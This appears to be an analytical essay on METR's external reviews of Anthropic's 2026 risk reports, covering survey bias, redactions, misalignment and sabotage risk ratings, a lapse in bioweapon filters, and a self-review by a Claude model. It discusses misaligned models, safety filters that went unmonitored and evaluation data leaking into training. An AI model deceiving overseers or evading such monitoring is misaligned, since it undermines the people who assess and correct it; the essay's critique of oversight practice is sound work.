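Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can also bias a survey, even if nobody pressures them. Suppose that 80 of 100 staff think a model doesn't qualify and 20 think it does, but one in ten on each side ticks the wrong box. At first, 26 people appear to think the model qualifies. If the company contacts only those 26, it corrects eight mistakes and is left with 18, which is below the true figure of 20 because nobody checked for the two mistakes on the other side. METR saw summaries of Anthropic's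 follow-ups and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

### More detail and a better argument

Suppose Anthropic had asked 1,000 well-informed people, in neutral words, how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and all of them had put the chance below 1%. That would have been good evidence that the model could not, but the argument from there to a "very low" risk of catastrophe would still have had two gaps.

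The first gap concerns Anthropic's use of AI research as an early proxy for other fields, which assumed that models would automate AI research before, say, weapons research. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of model and expert performance in each field.

The second gap is that research could become dangerously fast without being fully automated. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while people only chose the direction, research might still accelerate enough to cause the harms that Anthropic described. Showing that a model can't fully automate research therefore doesn't rule out those harms.

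The table gives METR's verdicts on three of the main claims in the updated version of its review.

| Anthropic's claim | Strength of reasoning | Enough information? | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes | Yes |
| This is enough to call the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
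| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes | Yes |

METR agreed with the final conclusion mostly for reasons that weren't in Anthropic's report. Its own tests had shown limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of science. Based on Anthropic's original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. The months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but they came too late to inform the February decision on whether to release it.

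Some extra detail would have helped in Anthropic's published risk report. Anthropic privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used the model, and the model's results on a capability index. METR found that this information made it more likely that the risk was low. The information was useful because it added new kinds of evidence about the model.

### What changed in the updated review

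METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April and published both in May. In the updated version, METR does not criticize how Anthropic presented its evidence, but only because METR assumed Anthropic would correct two statements.

The original version of METR (2026) rated one of these as a significant issue. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. The other correction was smaller. The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but the report left out "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

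Both corrections make the report more accurate, but neither fixes its argument. METR's judgement that the evidence was inadequate is the same in both versions. METR recommends reading the original review because it covers the report as Anthropic first published it. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to redact or veto the review, but Anthropic did neither.

### Redactions and evidence that was never in the report

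In March, METR had published a review of another Anthropic document, the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though it thought more analysis would have improved some parts. It had more objections to the reasoning. Length doesn't seem to explain why the reasoning was weaker than the information. Anthropic's February risk report spends 45 pages on sabotage and five on automated research, and METR found weak reasoning on both subjects.

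For the sabotage review, Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, including five passages removed from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR then assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Readers of the public version could therefore learn what an informed outsider thought of the missing text.

Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the section on automated research. Yet the section depended heavily on private evidence, including the survey, internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of faster research. Anthropic had summarised this evidence without printing it, so there was no text to black out, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. A count of redactions can therefore be misleading, because this section had none and got no outside check on what was missing, unlike the document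 with five removed passages. Anthropic's disclosure rule has the same weakness, because it covers text the company removes from a report but not evidence it never puts in.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second risk report under the policy on 14 August. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and has a coverage date of 15 July, so Anthropic took all 30 days that the policy allows to publish it. The table compares the report's ratings with those from February.

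| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No increase reported |

Readers disagreed even about which ratings had changed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", but February's summary table had rated it "very low". The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic wrote just below that table that the risks were "low" for all four categories.

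The change in the misalignment rating is also hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose "low" to reflect its uncertainty. This is a sensible precaution, but the rating now combines an estimate of the risk with an allowance for error in that estimate, and readers can't separate the two.

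Anthropic broke the misalignment risk down in more detail, into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. For each part, it considered how likely the problem was, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. thezvi calls these steps accounting identities, meaning they are true by definition but useful only if someone can estimate the parts.

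Anthropic called widespread unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and considered the resulting harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Two readers could accept both statements and still reach estimates of expected harm that differ by a factor of 25. One might assume a 1% chance of misalignment with 20% of the harm remaining, and the other a 10% chance with 50% remaining.

The report also lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and argues that each is unlikely. thezvi objects that this is little evidence about dangers that nobody listed. Anthropic wrote its arguments with those eight in mind, so they are a weak test of whether its reasoning would hold for others. Discussing each of the eight at greater length would not answer the objection.

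### A gap that February's report missed

The correction to February's rating for known weapons came from a fact Anthropic did not have when it wrote the first report. According to The Next Web, the filters that block requests for help with biological weapons had not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges with the models. February's report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, so a more precise estimate of the risks it did consider would not have helped.

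Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from tests in which people deliberately attack a model. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the rest, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring about the transcripts that staff read, but by the rule of three, up to about one in ten of the unread exercises could still have contained something concerning. The larger doubt is whether Sonnet 5 failed to flag real cases. If staff had also read 3,000 random unflagged exchanges and found nothing, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 1,000, or about 133,000 exchanges. To rule out rare misuse, Anthropic would need to know how often its search misses a real case, which it could measure by planting known examples. Anthropic concluded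 that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist.

### A review by Anthropic's own model

The August report includes a review that an instance of Claude Mythos 5 wrote of a draft. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model began by acknowledging that a Claude model has a conflict of interest when reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and it called the draft candid and largely faithful.

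The review nevertheless described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into training data. The review also criticised Anthropic for withholding an entire incident that was, in the model's assessment, among the most informative about alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version.

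Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. Readers therefore know that the 186-page report leaves out an important incident, but not whether the incident makes the risk look higher or lower. A model with access to the company's files can find omissions that outsiders would never suspect, but the company built the model, chose its instructions and decided what to do with its findings. An outside reviewer with the same access could have told readers whether the incident affected the "low" rating, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested such a review when the report came out.

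METR commented on Anthropic's methods again in the autumn. In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* included an item headed "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". METR's spring reviews had also questioned the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

### A review of four companies at once

In February and March 2026, METR tried a different procedure with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to veto the report, whereas Anthropic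 had that right in the spring reviews.

The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted no additional information important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement can be more useful than a page of visible redactions because it addresses whether the missing material matters. But METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledges that this was subjective. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details that the statement doesn't mention.

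Companies could also avoid an unwelcome finding by leaving the project. METR would not tell anyone if a company left before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether any company besides the four in the report started and withdrew. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, a report on the rest will make the industry look safer than it is, however carefully METR assesses each one.

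METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected both the exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, though a customer choosing between two developers would have wanted them.

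### More access and a missing number

Anthropic has since given METR more access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of how the models are built.

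In a separate project, METR studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. METR's staff also disagreed on some points, so even without redactions, the report might not have contained a precise figure.

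Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This is a good reason to withhold the causes, but a weaker one to withhold a range for the overall rate, which would reveal much less about how to achieve it.

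The rate matters because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling as a threshold. A model can count as highly capable if AI progress reaches twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues. Both 1.6 and 2.4 times round to "around twice", but only 2.4 exceeds the threshold. If Anthropic crossed it, any heavily redacted risk report on the model would need an outside review.

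METR's estimate can't answer the question because it uses a different baseline, the company's pace a year earlier, when AI may already have been contributing. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood relative to the policy.
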